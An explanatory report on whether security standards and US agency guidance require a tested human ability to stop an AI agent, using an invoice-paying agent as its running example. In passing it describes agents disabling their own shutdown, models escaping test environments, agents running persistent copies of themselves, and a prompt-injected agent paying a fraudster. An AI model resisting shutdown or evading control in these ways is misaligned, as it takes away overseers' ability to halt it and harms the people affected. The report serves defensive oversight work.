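# Security standards and the human ability to stop an AI agent

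## What does it mean to stop an AI agent, and what is a security standard?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending messages, changing records or moving money, over many steps and with little supervision. Organisations that run agents can often show a certificate or an auditor's report on how they guard passwords, data and the software they buy. Such evidence does not necessarily show that a person there could stop a running agent completely and in time. People easily confuse security with the ability to stop an agent because the tools overlap. For instance, withdrawing an access key is a routine security measure and also one way to stop an agent.

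### The agent and its harness

A company might use an agent to check and pay invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, a program passes its text to a large language model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a request for the matching purchase order, which the program fetches from the accounts system and passes back. The model then produces a second request, to pay the supplier £8,200 on Friday, and the program sends that payment order to the bank. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing. Under its definition, a system without such a loop is not an agent.

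The program around the model is called the harness. It carries out the model's requests and holds the permissions, which here are the login to the accounts system and the key to the bank's payment service. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop, and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Both are outside the model, and stopping an agent doesn't require distinguishing them, so "harness" here covers both.

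Stopping an agent depends on this division. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and that nothing happens until a program with access to the account executes it. The same is true of a payment, and of any output in which a model resists being shut down, which has no effect unless the harness acts on it. Perez argues that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures will halt it whatever the model produces. He adds that this holds only if the agent cannot alter the controls. If the invoice agent can run commands on the machine that hosts it, the harness may carry out a request that disables the stop.

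### Where a person can stop it, and what goes on afterwards

The lightest intervention is to tell the model to stop paying invoices. If the model complies, it makes no further requests. But the message may not reach it until the current step ends, and Perez describes even a firm instruction as one more consideration that the model weighs. The instruction also does not affect Friday's payment, which is already with the bank.

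Ending the harness process halts the loop whether or not the model complies, because no program is left to carry out its requests. The bank will still pay on Friday, since its queue does not depend on the company's computer. If the agent had asked a second agent, run by another service, to check suppliers' bank details, that task continues too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case of this kind. An operator cancels a task and receives confirmation, revokes the access token that started it, and sees the local process exit. But a remote queue had already accepted a message, and a worker on another system can still turn that message into a completed transaction. All three observations are correct, but together they do not establish that the work has ended. The confirmation is especially weak evidence. Zhu and Wang note that MCP and A2A, two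 protocols agents use to reach tools and hand work to each other, treat cancellation as an attempt and do not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

Credential revocation means withdrawing the keys, tokens or accounts an agent uses to reach other systems. Those systems enforce it, so the bank refuses new orders even if the harness is still running. But the agent may have already used its token to obtain another one, and an order the bank accepted while the key was valid may still go through. Ending an agent's session also does not by itself remove its identity. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a compromised agent that has only had its access revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat.

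A fourth place to stop an agent is the network, including the link to the model. Many companies rent a model from a provider and reach it over the internet. If that link is cut, the harness gets no new output from the model, so the agent makes no new decisions. But the harness still has its credentials, and it can finish its current step or leave a script running that it launched earlier. Blocking all of the harness's outgoing traffic is stronger, but it does not affect the bank's queue either. Cutting a connection can even start a task. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program set to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Whoever stops that agent has to disable the waiting task first.

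Switching off the host machine ends every process on it but does not affect anything the agent started elsewhere. Some products can instead shut down only the agent's sandbox, a closed-off compartment of the machine in which it runs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relays that in NVIDIA's OpenShell software, restarting a sandbox invalidates the old credentials, and deleting it cuts off its supervisor so that a frozen agent cannot resume. These are descriptions of the product's functions, not results of an independent test. The paper also repeats an observation, cited by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, that stopping an agent may require a separate intervention on each of its sub-agents.

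None of the five places is sufficient alone, at least for an agent that schedules or delegates work. Lu therefore proposes a coordinated shutdown. The surrounding system keeps a record, which the agent cannot modify, of everything the agent starts or hands on. To stop the agent, a controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Lu writes about agents under test, but agents in ordinary use leave behind the same kinds of tasks, schedules and access. If entries are missing from the record, the operator either misses some of the agent's work or has to interrupt unrelated tasks. Some evidence suggests that the receiving systems must also take part. In a small test suite that Zhu and Wang built, a scheduled effect still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the authority behind it. It failed when the receiving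 side also blocked orders under the old authority. The suite involved no real outside providers, so it shows how the problem can occur but not how often it does.

Even then, a stop can't reverse a payment that has settled, and getting the money back depends on the recipient or the bank. A sudden halt can also do damage. Perez compares it to a process plant, where cutting the power without regard to heat and pressure may cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The harm is milder with the invoice agent, but if someone kills it after it sends a payment and before it records it, the next run may pay the supplier twice. A stop is therefore a human decision that ends the agent's activity, including queued and delegated work, and leaves the affected systems in a safe state.

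### Four claims about a stop

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under the report's definition of interruptibility, the people in charge of an agent must be able to pause it, redirect it, stop it and undo what it has done, safely and whenever they choose. The agent must have no way to interfere with the means they use to do this. The definition is demanding, since a company that can shut down an agent's harness but can't reverse a payment the agent made meets only part of it.

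An organisation that says it can stop its agents may mean that there is a way to stop them, that someone is authorised to use it, that it works, or that someone has shown that it works. Any of the first three can be true while the one after it is false.

A stop exists if there is a command, a switch or a procedure, but that doesn't settle who has the authority to use it. In the invoice case, an engineer may be able to end the harness process, while only the finance director may suspend payments and only the treasury team can withdraw the bank key. On a Saturday night the engineer may be the only one awake. People who are allowed to stop a machine may also fail to do so. Perez recounts that in February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. For more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked stop button that any of them was allowed to press, until a transit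 employee halted the machine. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Control over who can stop an agent can also be too loose. In another case in Perez, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because it was told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

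Whether a stop button works depends on the software behind it, whatever the button is called. In *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that in every one, some action could still take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

Confirming that a stop worked requires a check by something separate from both the agent and the software that performed the stop. Lu calls this an independent verifier. It looks for processes still running, pending tasks and access that should have been removed. This is fairly easy, because a verifier does not need to understand invoices to see whether a process is running or a key still opens an account. Its finding covers only the conditions it checked, and a change to the relevant configuration requires a new check.

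### What a security standard is

A security standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations for protecting information and the systems that hold it. Most standards list security controls, which are safeguards an auditor can check, such as promptly removing the accounts of departing staff. Organisations can claim to follow a standard in three ways, which carry different weight.

In certification, an outside body audits an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. The best-known standard used for this is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The certificate applies to the organisation's system for managing security, within a scope that the organisation defines. It does not certify each product, so a reader has to check whether that scope includes the payment agent.

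In an attestation, an independent accountant examines the controls that a company describes and gives a professional opinion on them. SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers give to their customers, are attestations. The report lists findings and exceptions, and there is no pass mark. Two companies with SOC 2 reports may have quite different controls.

Voluntary guidance, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out good practice but does not lead to a certificate. An organisation that says it follows the guidance is usually relying on its own assessment.

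In a survey of forty instruments that govern AI, Perez classes both ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as not legally binding. A company can still seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess a control's design and its operating effectiveness. Design is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked in practice over a period, often several months. In SOC 2, a Type 1 report covers design at a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period.

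Suppose one of the company's controls lets the finance director have the agent's bank key withdrawn within fifteen minutes. An auditor can judge the design by reading the procedure and confirming that the director has the authority and that the bank's service supports withdrawal. To judge whether the control works in practice, the auditor needs cases in which it was used. Routine controls provide many. If forty people left the company last year, for example, the auditor can pick a sample and check when each account was closed. But an emergency stop may never have been used. If nobody had cause to withdraw the key, the auditor has nothing to sample and can report only that the control did not operate during the period. The company can therefore have a sound design and a clean report even though nobody has ever tried the stop. A planned drill would give the auditor a case to examine, provided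 that it tests the whole stop and not just the withdrawal of the key.

### Security for the owner, harm to others

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see information. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys information improperly. Availability means that authorised users can use systems and data when they need them.

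An agent can harm people while the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its owner's systems remain intact. For example, the invoice agent might begin to treat small suppliers' invoices as suspicious and withhold payment, so that a cleaning firm waits six weeks and cannot pay its staff. No outsider has seen the company's data, the ledger records each withheld payment correctly, and every system is running. The agent has used only the permissions it was meant to have. If integrity is read broadly to include correct processing, wrongly withholding an invoice would count as a processing error, but an agent that applies a harsh payment policy exactly as the company wrote it would not violate integrity. Even under the broad reading, the cleaners' wages would lie outside the systems that the company's security programme exists to protect.

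Security controls help people stop an agent. People need an inventory of keys to know which ones to withdraw, and protected logs to reconstruct what the agent delegated. But measures that keep a service available can make stopping harder. Companies commonly run software that automatically restarts a failed service, so that payments continue overnight. The same software will restart a harness that someone has killed on purpose, unless that person knows to disable the restart first.

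## Can general security standards test whether an agent can be stopped?

A company that runs agents may already hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and many suppliers to the US government also work from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. All three predate the spread of AI agents, but they may still apply because they cover software and accounts at length, and an agent is software that acts through accounts. Whether they can test people's ability to stop an agent depends on what the auditor has to check, and the company under audit decides much of that.

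### SOC 2

SOC 2 auditors judge a company's controls against the brief criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC6.2 requires a company to remove users' credentials once it no longer authorises their access. CC7.4 requires it to respond to security incidents through a defined programme that includes containing them. A misbehaving agent could count as an incident, because CC7.2 has companies watch for signs of error as well as attack, and CC7.3 treats an event as an incident if it has led, or could lead, to a failure to meet the company's objectives.

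AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion, which describe good practice. Several would help someone trying to stop an agent. Under one, the company removes the credentials of people and software when they are no longer needed. Under others, it ends a threat by removing unauthorised access and sets a suitable time frame for its response. But an auditor does not have to assess whether the company addresses each point, and management may adapt a point or consider something else instead. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that a 2022 edition revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), AICPA also stressed at the time that whether a point applies depends on the circumstances.

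Most of the testing that AICPA calls for is of recovery. A point of focus under CC7.5 suggests periodic tests of the incident-recovery plan, including scenarios in which key people are unavailable. That would suit a company whose engineer is alone on a Saturday night. Criterion A1.3 itself includes testing recovery procedures, but it applies only when the report covers availability. In both cases the company tests whether it can get its systems running again. It could pass by restoring its accounts system from a backup, and that might restart the agent too. For the response to a live incident, the points of focus suggest periodically evaluating the procedures and their design, which a company could do without a live test.

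Many of the criteria apply only so far as a company needs them "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the company's commitments to its customers and its own requirements for the system. If the invoice company's contracts promise that it can halt its payment agent, and any work the agent has handed on, within fifteen minutes, the auditor judges the controls partly against that promise. If the contracts promise only that the payment service will be up 99.9 per cent of the time, the objectives favour keeping the agent running.

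The company also chooses which categories its SOC 2 report covers. One category, processing integrity, is about whether processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised. A payment that goes out after the finance director has ordered a stop looks like a failure of authorisation, so an auditor reporting on this category would have good reason to ask about it. But many companies could leave the category out and still have a SOC 2 report.

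### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO sells the text of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, so the public can see only the titles of the 93 controls in its Annex A. They include access rights (5.18), information security in supplier agreements (5.20), response to information security incidents (5.26) and ICT readiness for business continuity (5.30). All four are relevant to stopping an agent. But the titles do not show what an auditor has to test, so they are not enough to conclude that the standard leaves out stopping.

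To be certified, a company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs to treat them, and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. If the risk assessment includes an agent that pays the wrong people and will not stop, the audit covers the controls chosen for that risk. If the assessment omits this risk, an auditor may still ask whether the assessment is adequate, but has no control to check. A customer who wants to know what a certificate means for stopping an agent therefore needs to see both the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability.

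Some companies try to save work by matching controls across standards. The Art of Service's *AC-12 Session Termination* matches SP 800-53's control on ending a user's session with two controls in Annex A, "clear desk and clear screen" and "information access restriction". This is one vendor's mapping and weak evidence of what ISO intended, but it shows how a company could mark "session termination" as met using evidence about unattended screens.

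### Eight controls in SP 800-53

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, is more detailed, and its text is free. It groups controls into families, such as access control (AC) and incident response (IR), and many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. Its companion, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and records, interviewing people, and testing something by using it and comparing the result with what they expected. According to *800-53a*, revolveruk30's notes on SP 800-53A, the methods apply to written procedures, the hardware and software that enforce them, and activities that people carry out. The table applies the three methods to each of the eight controls most closely related to stopping an agent.

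| Control | What ends or changes | Who sets the limit | What an assessor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-12, session termination | A user's session and its processes, except those the user created to continue | The organisation picks the triggers, and the system then acts automatically | Examine the triggers, interview administrators, set off a trigger and see whether the session ends |
| AC-17(9), disconnect or disable access | Remote access to the system | The organisation sets the time | Examine the procedure, ask who may disconnect, operate the disconnect function |
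| SC-10, network disconnect | The network connection behind a communications session | The organisation sets the idle time | Examine settings, interview network staff, leave a connection idle and see whether it closes |
| IR-3, incident response testing | Nothing directly, since the organisation is testing its own response | The organisation picks the tests and how often to run them | Examine plans and results, interview the people who took part |
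| IR-4(5), automatic disabling of the system | The whole system | The organisation defines the violations that trigger it | Examine the configuration, ask who chose the triggers, set one off on a test copy |
| PE-10, emergency shutoff | Electrical power to chosen equipment | The organisation picks the equipment and the place for the switches | Inspect the switches, ask staff who may use them, test the shutoff |
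| CP-12, safe mode | Every function outside a restricted set | The organisation defines the conditions and the restrictions | Examine both, interview operators, create the condition and watch the system |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Whatever the organisation lists for each failure, which can include shutting down processes | The organisation lists the failures and the procedures | Examine the list, interview operators, simulate a failure |

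AC-12 covers sessions that a process opens on a user's behalf, so it seems like the natural control for an agent. It ends every process in such a session except those the user specifically created to continue after the session ends. This exception is sensible for a person who starts an overnight backup and then logs out. With an agent, the exception covers much of what someone stopping the agent would need to end, such as a scheduled payment or a script left running, so a company could fully satisfy AC-12 without stopping any of these.

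AC-17(9) comes closer to a human stop because it requires a capability to cut remote access within a set time. How well it fits depends on the direction of that access. If an outside vendor hosts the invoice agent and the agent connects to the company's accounts system, the control fits well, because cutting the connection locks the agent out. If the agent runs inside the company and connects to the bank, the system being accessed remotely is the bank's, and the company's own AC-17(9) capability does not cut that access.

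An audit may not include the control for disconnecting or disabling access. CSF Tools' *AC-17(9): Disconnect or Disable Access* lists it only in the baselines for operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment. A baseline is the set of controls an organisation starts with, so a company with ordinary office systems would have to choose to add this one.

The US defence department's guidance sets a firmer obligation. STIG Viewer's *General Purpose Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) reproduces a check in which the assessor verifies that an operating system can disconnect or disable remote access "immediately", and records a finding if it cannot. The organisation cannot choose its own time limit or decide whether a missing capability counts. But the check only establishes that the capability exists on one operating system. It does not test whether staff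 can use it under pressure, or what continues elsewhere afterwards. *AC-17 (09) Remote Access (Disconnect / Disable Access)*, from the software vendor Mendix, advises customers to name the people who will disconnect users, set a time limit such as ten minutes from detection, and practise regularly. The control itself requires only that the organisation provide the capability.

IR-4(5) is the control that most clearly addresses faulty software. According to myctrl.tools' *IR-4(5) Automatic Disabling Of System*, the violations that trigger it can include serious software errors that could harm the organisation's work or endanger people. An agent paying the wrong suppliers could meet that description. The same guidance has organisations consider whether automatic disabling conflicts with their plans for continuity of operations, and a company that values uninterrupted payments may decide that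 it does. Because the control is automatic, using it shows that a rule can disable the system, but the organisation still has to show that a person can do so when no rule is triggered.

Of the remaining controls, PE-10 is of little use to a company that rents its computers, because the power switch is in the provider's building. CP-12 and SI-17 are more promising, since they deal with leaving systems in a safe state. For the invoice agent, safe mode might let it read invoices but not send payment orders. The company would have to define that mode itself.

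IR-3 is where a stand-down drill, a planned exercise in which staff order a working agent to stop and someone else checks what remains, would most naturally fit. Nothing would prevent a company from naming such a drill as its IR-3 test. A discussion around a table of what staff would do is also an accepted form of incident response test, and it costs a morning. (NIST staff are considering changes to a separate guide on incident response, as Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, set out.)

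The assessment methods are also flexible. NIST describes the procedures in SP 800-53A as a starting point that organisations and assessors can tailor. According to a summary in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, the organisation decides the extent, rigour and intensity of an assessment. NIST also lets assessors select the depth and coverage of individual steps. A "test" can therefore range from pressing the disconnect button once on a spare machine to pressing it on a live agent and searching three other companies' systems for leftover work.

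### What access, data and supply-chain controls contribute

Controls over credentials are the most useful for stopping an agent because they work even if it ignores every command. How quickly they work depends on the credential. Many systems use access tokens, short pieces of data that a program presents with each request. An identity service issues the token, and the receiving system can verify it in two ways. It can check each request with the identity service, so that a revocation takes effect at the next request. Alternatively, the identity service can sign the token and write an expiry time into it, and the receiving system checks only the signature and expiry time. The second method is faster and keeps working if the identity service is down, but the receiving system will accept a revoked token until it expires.

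If the invoice agent receives a sixty-minute self-contained token at 14:00 and the finance director has it revoked at 14:05, the accounts system will keep accepting it until 15:00. Revocation still has some value, because the agent cannot get a new token when the old one expires. To narrow the gap, the company could issue five-minute tokens or send every receiving system a list of revoked ones, but both options add traffic and parts that can fail. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents don't run indefinitely. Neither revocation nor expiry would stop orders already sent to the bank.

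An assessor could easily miss the fifty-five minutes. According to grokify's *AC*, an unofficial rendering of NIST's data, assessors check that an organisation disables accounts in time by examining audit records and system-generated lists of disabled accounts, interviewing administrators, and testing the mechanisms for managing accounts. Here the list would correctly show that the company disabled the agent's account at 14:05. To discover the problem, somebody would have to present the old token to the accounts system at 14:06.

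Data-protection law has two provisions that people can mistake for a requirement to test a stop. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing how well their security measures work. Testing is therefore a legal duty, but it concerns the security of personal data. If the invoice agent began emailing sole traders' bank details to strangers, the ability to halt it would plausibly be one of those security measures, and the duty to test would cover it. If the agent wrongly withholds money from a cleaning firm, all the personal data may still be secure, and Article 32 barely applies. The article also lists the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident, where the emphasis is again on getting systems back up.

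Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can obtain "human intervention", put their point of view and contest the outcome. The right to human intervention gives one person a remedy against one decision, usually after the fact, and a company can comply with it without ever stopping the agent. Suppose an agent refuses credit to a sole trader, and a clerk overturns the refusal after she asks for a human to review it. The agent is still running, and it refuses the next applicant on the same mistaken ground. If the company had shut the agent down instead, her refusal would have stood until somebody reviewed it.

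Supply-chain controls cover where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported on guidance from the US National Security Agency that divides an AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The guidance recommends checking files with hashes and digital signatures, and asking suppliers for a bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a system. Someone stopping an agent could use that inventory to find services that might be holding its delegated work. The guidance also suggests contract terms such as audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities, which a customer could use to require a supplier to cancel work on demand. It also suggests a continuity-of-service term, which may oblige the supplier to keep working through a disruption.

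Knowing where a component came from does not show how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. A matching hash proves that the company has the same file the publisher released. If the published software lets an action through after a cancellation, as the frameworks in Khan's tests did, the company's copy has the same defect and its hash still matches. The same is true of a model whose developer is known and whose file is intact.

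### An audit in which every control passes

These limits can combine. In a hypothetical case, the invoice company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security and availability, and its auditor also assesses some SP 800-53 controls for a government customer.

At 9:50 one Tuesday, the invoice agent assigns a second agent, run by an outside service, to update the bank details of all 400 suppliers on file from their latest invoices. The second agent handles about one supplier a minute, using an account that the company gave the service under their contract. At 10:00 a clerk notices that a forged invoice has changed one supplier's details, and the finance director orders a stop. An engineer ends the harness process at 10:04. At 10:09 the identity team disables the invoice agent's account, within the company's fifteen-minute limit, and confirms that its tokens no longer work. The clerk corrects the record,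 and the team closes the incident at 10:30.

Nobody has told the outside service, so its agent keeps running until about 4:30 and changes roughly 380 more records, three of them based on other forged invoices. On Friday the company's regular payment run sends money to the wrong accounts.

Some months later, before anyone has connected the lost payments with the incident, the auditor picks the incident as a sample. The company withdrew the agent's access nine minutes after the order, so the access control passes. The team followed its incident programme and recorded each step. Session termination worked as AC-12 describes, and the task that kept running was one the agent had created to outlast the session. The company has a way to cut remote access. Staff discussed a similar scenario in a tabletop exercise in May, and in March they restored the accounts system from a backup. The company assessed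 the outside service within the past year, has a contract with it and keeps its SOC 2 report on file. The hashes of the agent's software match, and a security firm has tested the protection of personal data. Each of these findings is correct, and the auditor reports no exceptions.

A more suspicious auditor might have found the problem by searching for changes to the supplier file after 10:09, which would have revealed the service's account. Because CC7.4 includes containing an incident, the auditor would then have had grounds to report an exception. But CC7.4 does not require that search, and the auditor has little reason to run it because the incident record covers only the agent's own account.

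### Whether existing standards are enough

Some security practitioners think organisations can control agents largely with what they already have. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security vendor Xage Security, argues in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that zero-trust programmes already supply much of the framework for controlling agents. Zero trust is an approach in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the organisation's own network. He would give each agent its own identity, limit its authority to its current task, enforce those limits at machine speed, and revoke access when the agent's behaviour changes. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security says that existing defences against attackers still work but will have to cope with faster attacks. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests sorting agents into small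 groups, giving each workload an identity and using a cloud platform's existing controls to revoke access. All three work for companies that sell security products or services, and they offer professional judgement without measurements.

The argument still has strengths. The standards' wording fits agents better than their age suggests, since AC-12 covers processes that act for a user and SOC 2's points of focus cover software credentials. Giving an agent its own account also makes a mistaken stop less disruptive. When an agent uses an employee's account, revoking its access locks the employee out too, so a manager may hesitate to do it. And a company can start extending its existing controls now, with auditors who already know the material, while NIST continues separate work on agent identity.

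Greatwood's advice addresses much of the problem in the invented audit, but not all of it. The invoice agent already had its own account, which is why the identity team could disable it in five minutes. Limiting the agent's authority to its task would not have helped much by itself, because updating the 400 records took nearly seven hours and the authority would have lasted just as long. A revocation that reached the outside service, and that the service was bound to obey, would have helped. Greatwood's call to contain a compromised agent before its activity spreads could include such a revocation, if the company and the service both built it and agreed on who may use it. IT Brew asks whether that should be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer when AI is part of business software.

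So the existing standards leave room for a well-designed stop, but they don't oblige an auditor to look for one. Greatwood writes about what contractors should build and what their proposals should show, but a company that ignored him could still pass the audit above. Companies have this discretion for good reasons, since a hospital and an online shop should not have the same time limits or run the same drills. But even the company least inclined to test its stop can decide whether the audit includes a test.

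A company that wants an auditor to check whether its agent can be stopped can arrange this without a new standard. It can promise customers that it will halt a named agent, and any work the agent has delegated, within a stated time, which brings the promise into its SOC 2 examination. Under SP 800-53, it can name a stand-down drill as its incident response test and specify that an independent person will search the receiving systems afterwards. A customer can require either in a contract and check later whether it happened, because a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results. A SOC 3 report gives an opinion without that description, so the customer could not tell from it whether anyone had tried to stop the agent.

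## Do standards and guidance written for AI ask for a tested stop?

An organisation can pass an audit against the general standards without anyone trying to stop its agent. Guidance written for AI can address agents directly, so it could close that gap by specifying a test of whether they can be stopped. The closest US guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST issued on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are for handling agents that act outside their instructions, and one includes checking that shutdown mechanisms work before an agent runs again.

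### Five questions

A document can recommend a way to stop an agent without asking anyone to show that it works. For each key practice, the table shows whether the document requires a stop, who may use it, how fast it must work, how people should test it, and who receives the test results.

| Question | What the agencies recommend | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need a stop? | Mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" (practice 1.7), and automatic shutdown of affected runs (practice 6) | Whether to follow the practices at all, since all ten are voluntary |
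| Who may use it? | Practices 1.6 and 1.7, on control policy and termination, name no role. Senior leaders decide whether a run may start or resume | Who may order a stop while the agent is running |
| How fast must it be? | Practice 1.7 has only the word "rapidly" | A limit in seconds or minutes |
| How should people test it? | Red-team the control measures before deployment (1.9), run drills (2.2), and confirm before a restart that shutdown mechanisms function (7) | What form the drill takes and what counts as a pass |
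| Who hears the result? | Affected parties, government and sometimes the public hear about incidents (8 to 10) | Whether to publish the results of drills and checks |

These answers apply only to the documents in the table. ISO sells the texts of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, so the public cannot look up what they require without paying. The table also gives no answers for ETSI EN 304 223, a European security standard for AI, or the AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. It does not cover AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, CREST's standard for testing AI, the Berkeley profile for agentic AI, or the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, whose annex on catastrophic risk is still a draft. Their absence from the table does not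 mean that they leave out a stop. A customer who is offered a certificate under one of them can check its text against the same five questions.

### Who the key practices are for

The practices cover AI agents of the kind companies already run, although the title refers to "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order has US agencies use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is. The agencies define an SI agent as at least one generative model with software that gives it tools, and it may include sub-agents.

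The guidance is meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", meaning organisations that put such agents to use. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA described the audience more narrowly, saying the guidance was particularly for cutting-edge agents that have reduced safeguards and are not yet deployed, and for other high-risk systems that are not public. Developers often remove safeguards to test what a model can do, so an agent under evaluation may be more dangerous than the version customers later buy.

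The guidance focuses on testing because several developers disclosed over the summer of 2026 that models had got out of their test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. CISA, NSA and four allied agencies had already published guidance on adopting agents in May, so lawyers at Epstein Becker Green overstate the case in the National Law Review when they call the new guidance the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents.

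A company with an invoice agent is therefore a secondary audience. It can follow the practices, but some of them assume powers that only a developer has. For example, one practice is to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, but a company that rents its model from a provider does not hold them.

### What counts as an SI control incident

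*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) presents the agencies' practices as a response to rogue agents. The agencies' own term is "SI control incident". It applies when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The policy can be implicit. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the organisation is affected.

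In a footnote, the agencies compare a control incident with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violate law or security policy. That definition treats the information or system as the target, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but a control incident need not involve an intrusion. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

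This broader definition could cover the invoice agent that withholds money from small suppliers, but only if the company had a policy, even an unwritten one, that the agent should pay approved invoices and not judge suppliers itself. The definition does not apply if the company wrote the harsh payment rule, because the agent is then following instructions.

The word "uninstructed" also excludes many cases, because the agencies treat an agent as instructed if it acts on a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent reads) or if somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into its model. If an emailed invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a new account, and the agent obeys, the finance director needs to halt it just as urgently, but the payments do not make this an SI control incident. The invented audit, in which an outside service's agent copied false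 bank details from forged invoices into the supplier file, is also excluded because that agent was carrying out its assigned task.

The exclusion makes sense for a developer, which wants to learn whether the model departed from its mandate. An agent tricked by an outsider is a different engineering problem from one that departed on its own. The distinction is much less useful for deciding when to stop an agent, because somebody who sees £40,000 leave for an unknown account cannot tell in the first minute whether a fraudster or the model is responsible. An operator that adopts the practices would do better to apply its shutdown policy in both cases and determine the cause afterwards.

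Failed stops can also be hard to classify. An agent that disables its own shutdown command has compromised a measure for human oversight, so this would be a control incident if the act was significant and uninstructed. In Zhu and Wang's example, however, an operator cancels a task and a remote queue still completes it. The agent has done nothing uninstructed, and the fault is in the stop path. This might count as an "SI control near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that fell short of an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An organisation that records only events that fit these definitions could leave out the failures that would show whether its stop works.

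### Preparing the stop

Practice 1.7 has developers build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly once they detect an incident or a near-miss. Refusing one payment blocks an action but leaves the agent running, and cutting the agent's network access contains it without ending its activity. Because the agencies wrote "or", a developer could claim to follow the practice with a mechanism that never terminates the agent's activity.

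Under practice 1.6, the developer also writes a control policy that sets out its responses to defined scenarios, and builds software to enforce it automatically. Automation matters because of speed. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop earlier in the year warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. But automatic rules work only in the scenarios the developer foresaw. If a clerk notices something odd that no rule covers, a person with the authority to halt the agent is still needed, and neither 1.6 nor 1.7 mentions such a person.

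Other measures that the agencies list under "Prepare", the first of their five stages, would make a stop easier:

- Where possible, developers use infrastructure for a single run and limit agents' communication with one another to intended channels. Fewer places then remain where work could continue after a stop.
- Developers send any network traffic that the agent needs through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted addresses. An operator can then cut off the agent's outside contacts at one point.
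- Developers map and restrict "persistence mechanisms", the means by which an agent could keep going or come back. The agencies single out channels for copying the model's weights and for running a model unmonitored. If an agent has started a copy of itself elsewhere, ending the original harness does nothing to the copy.

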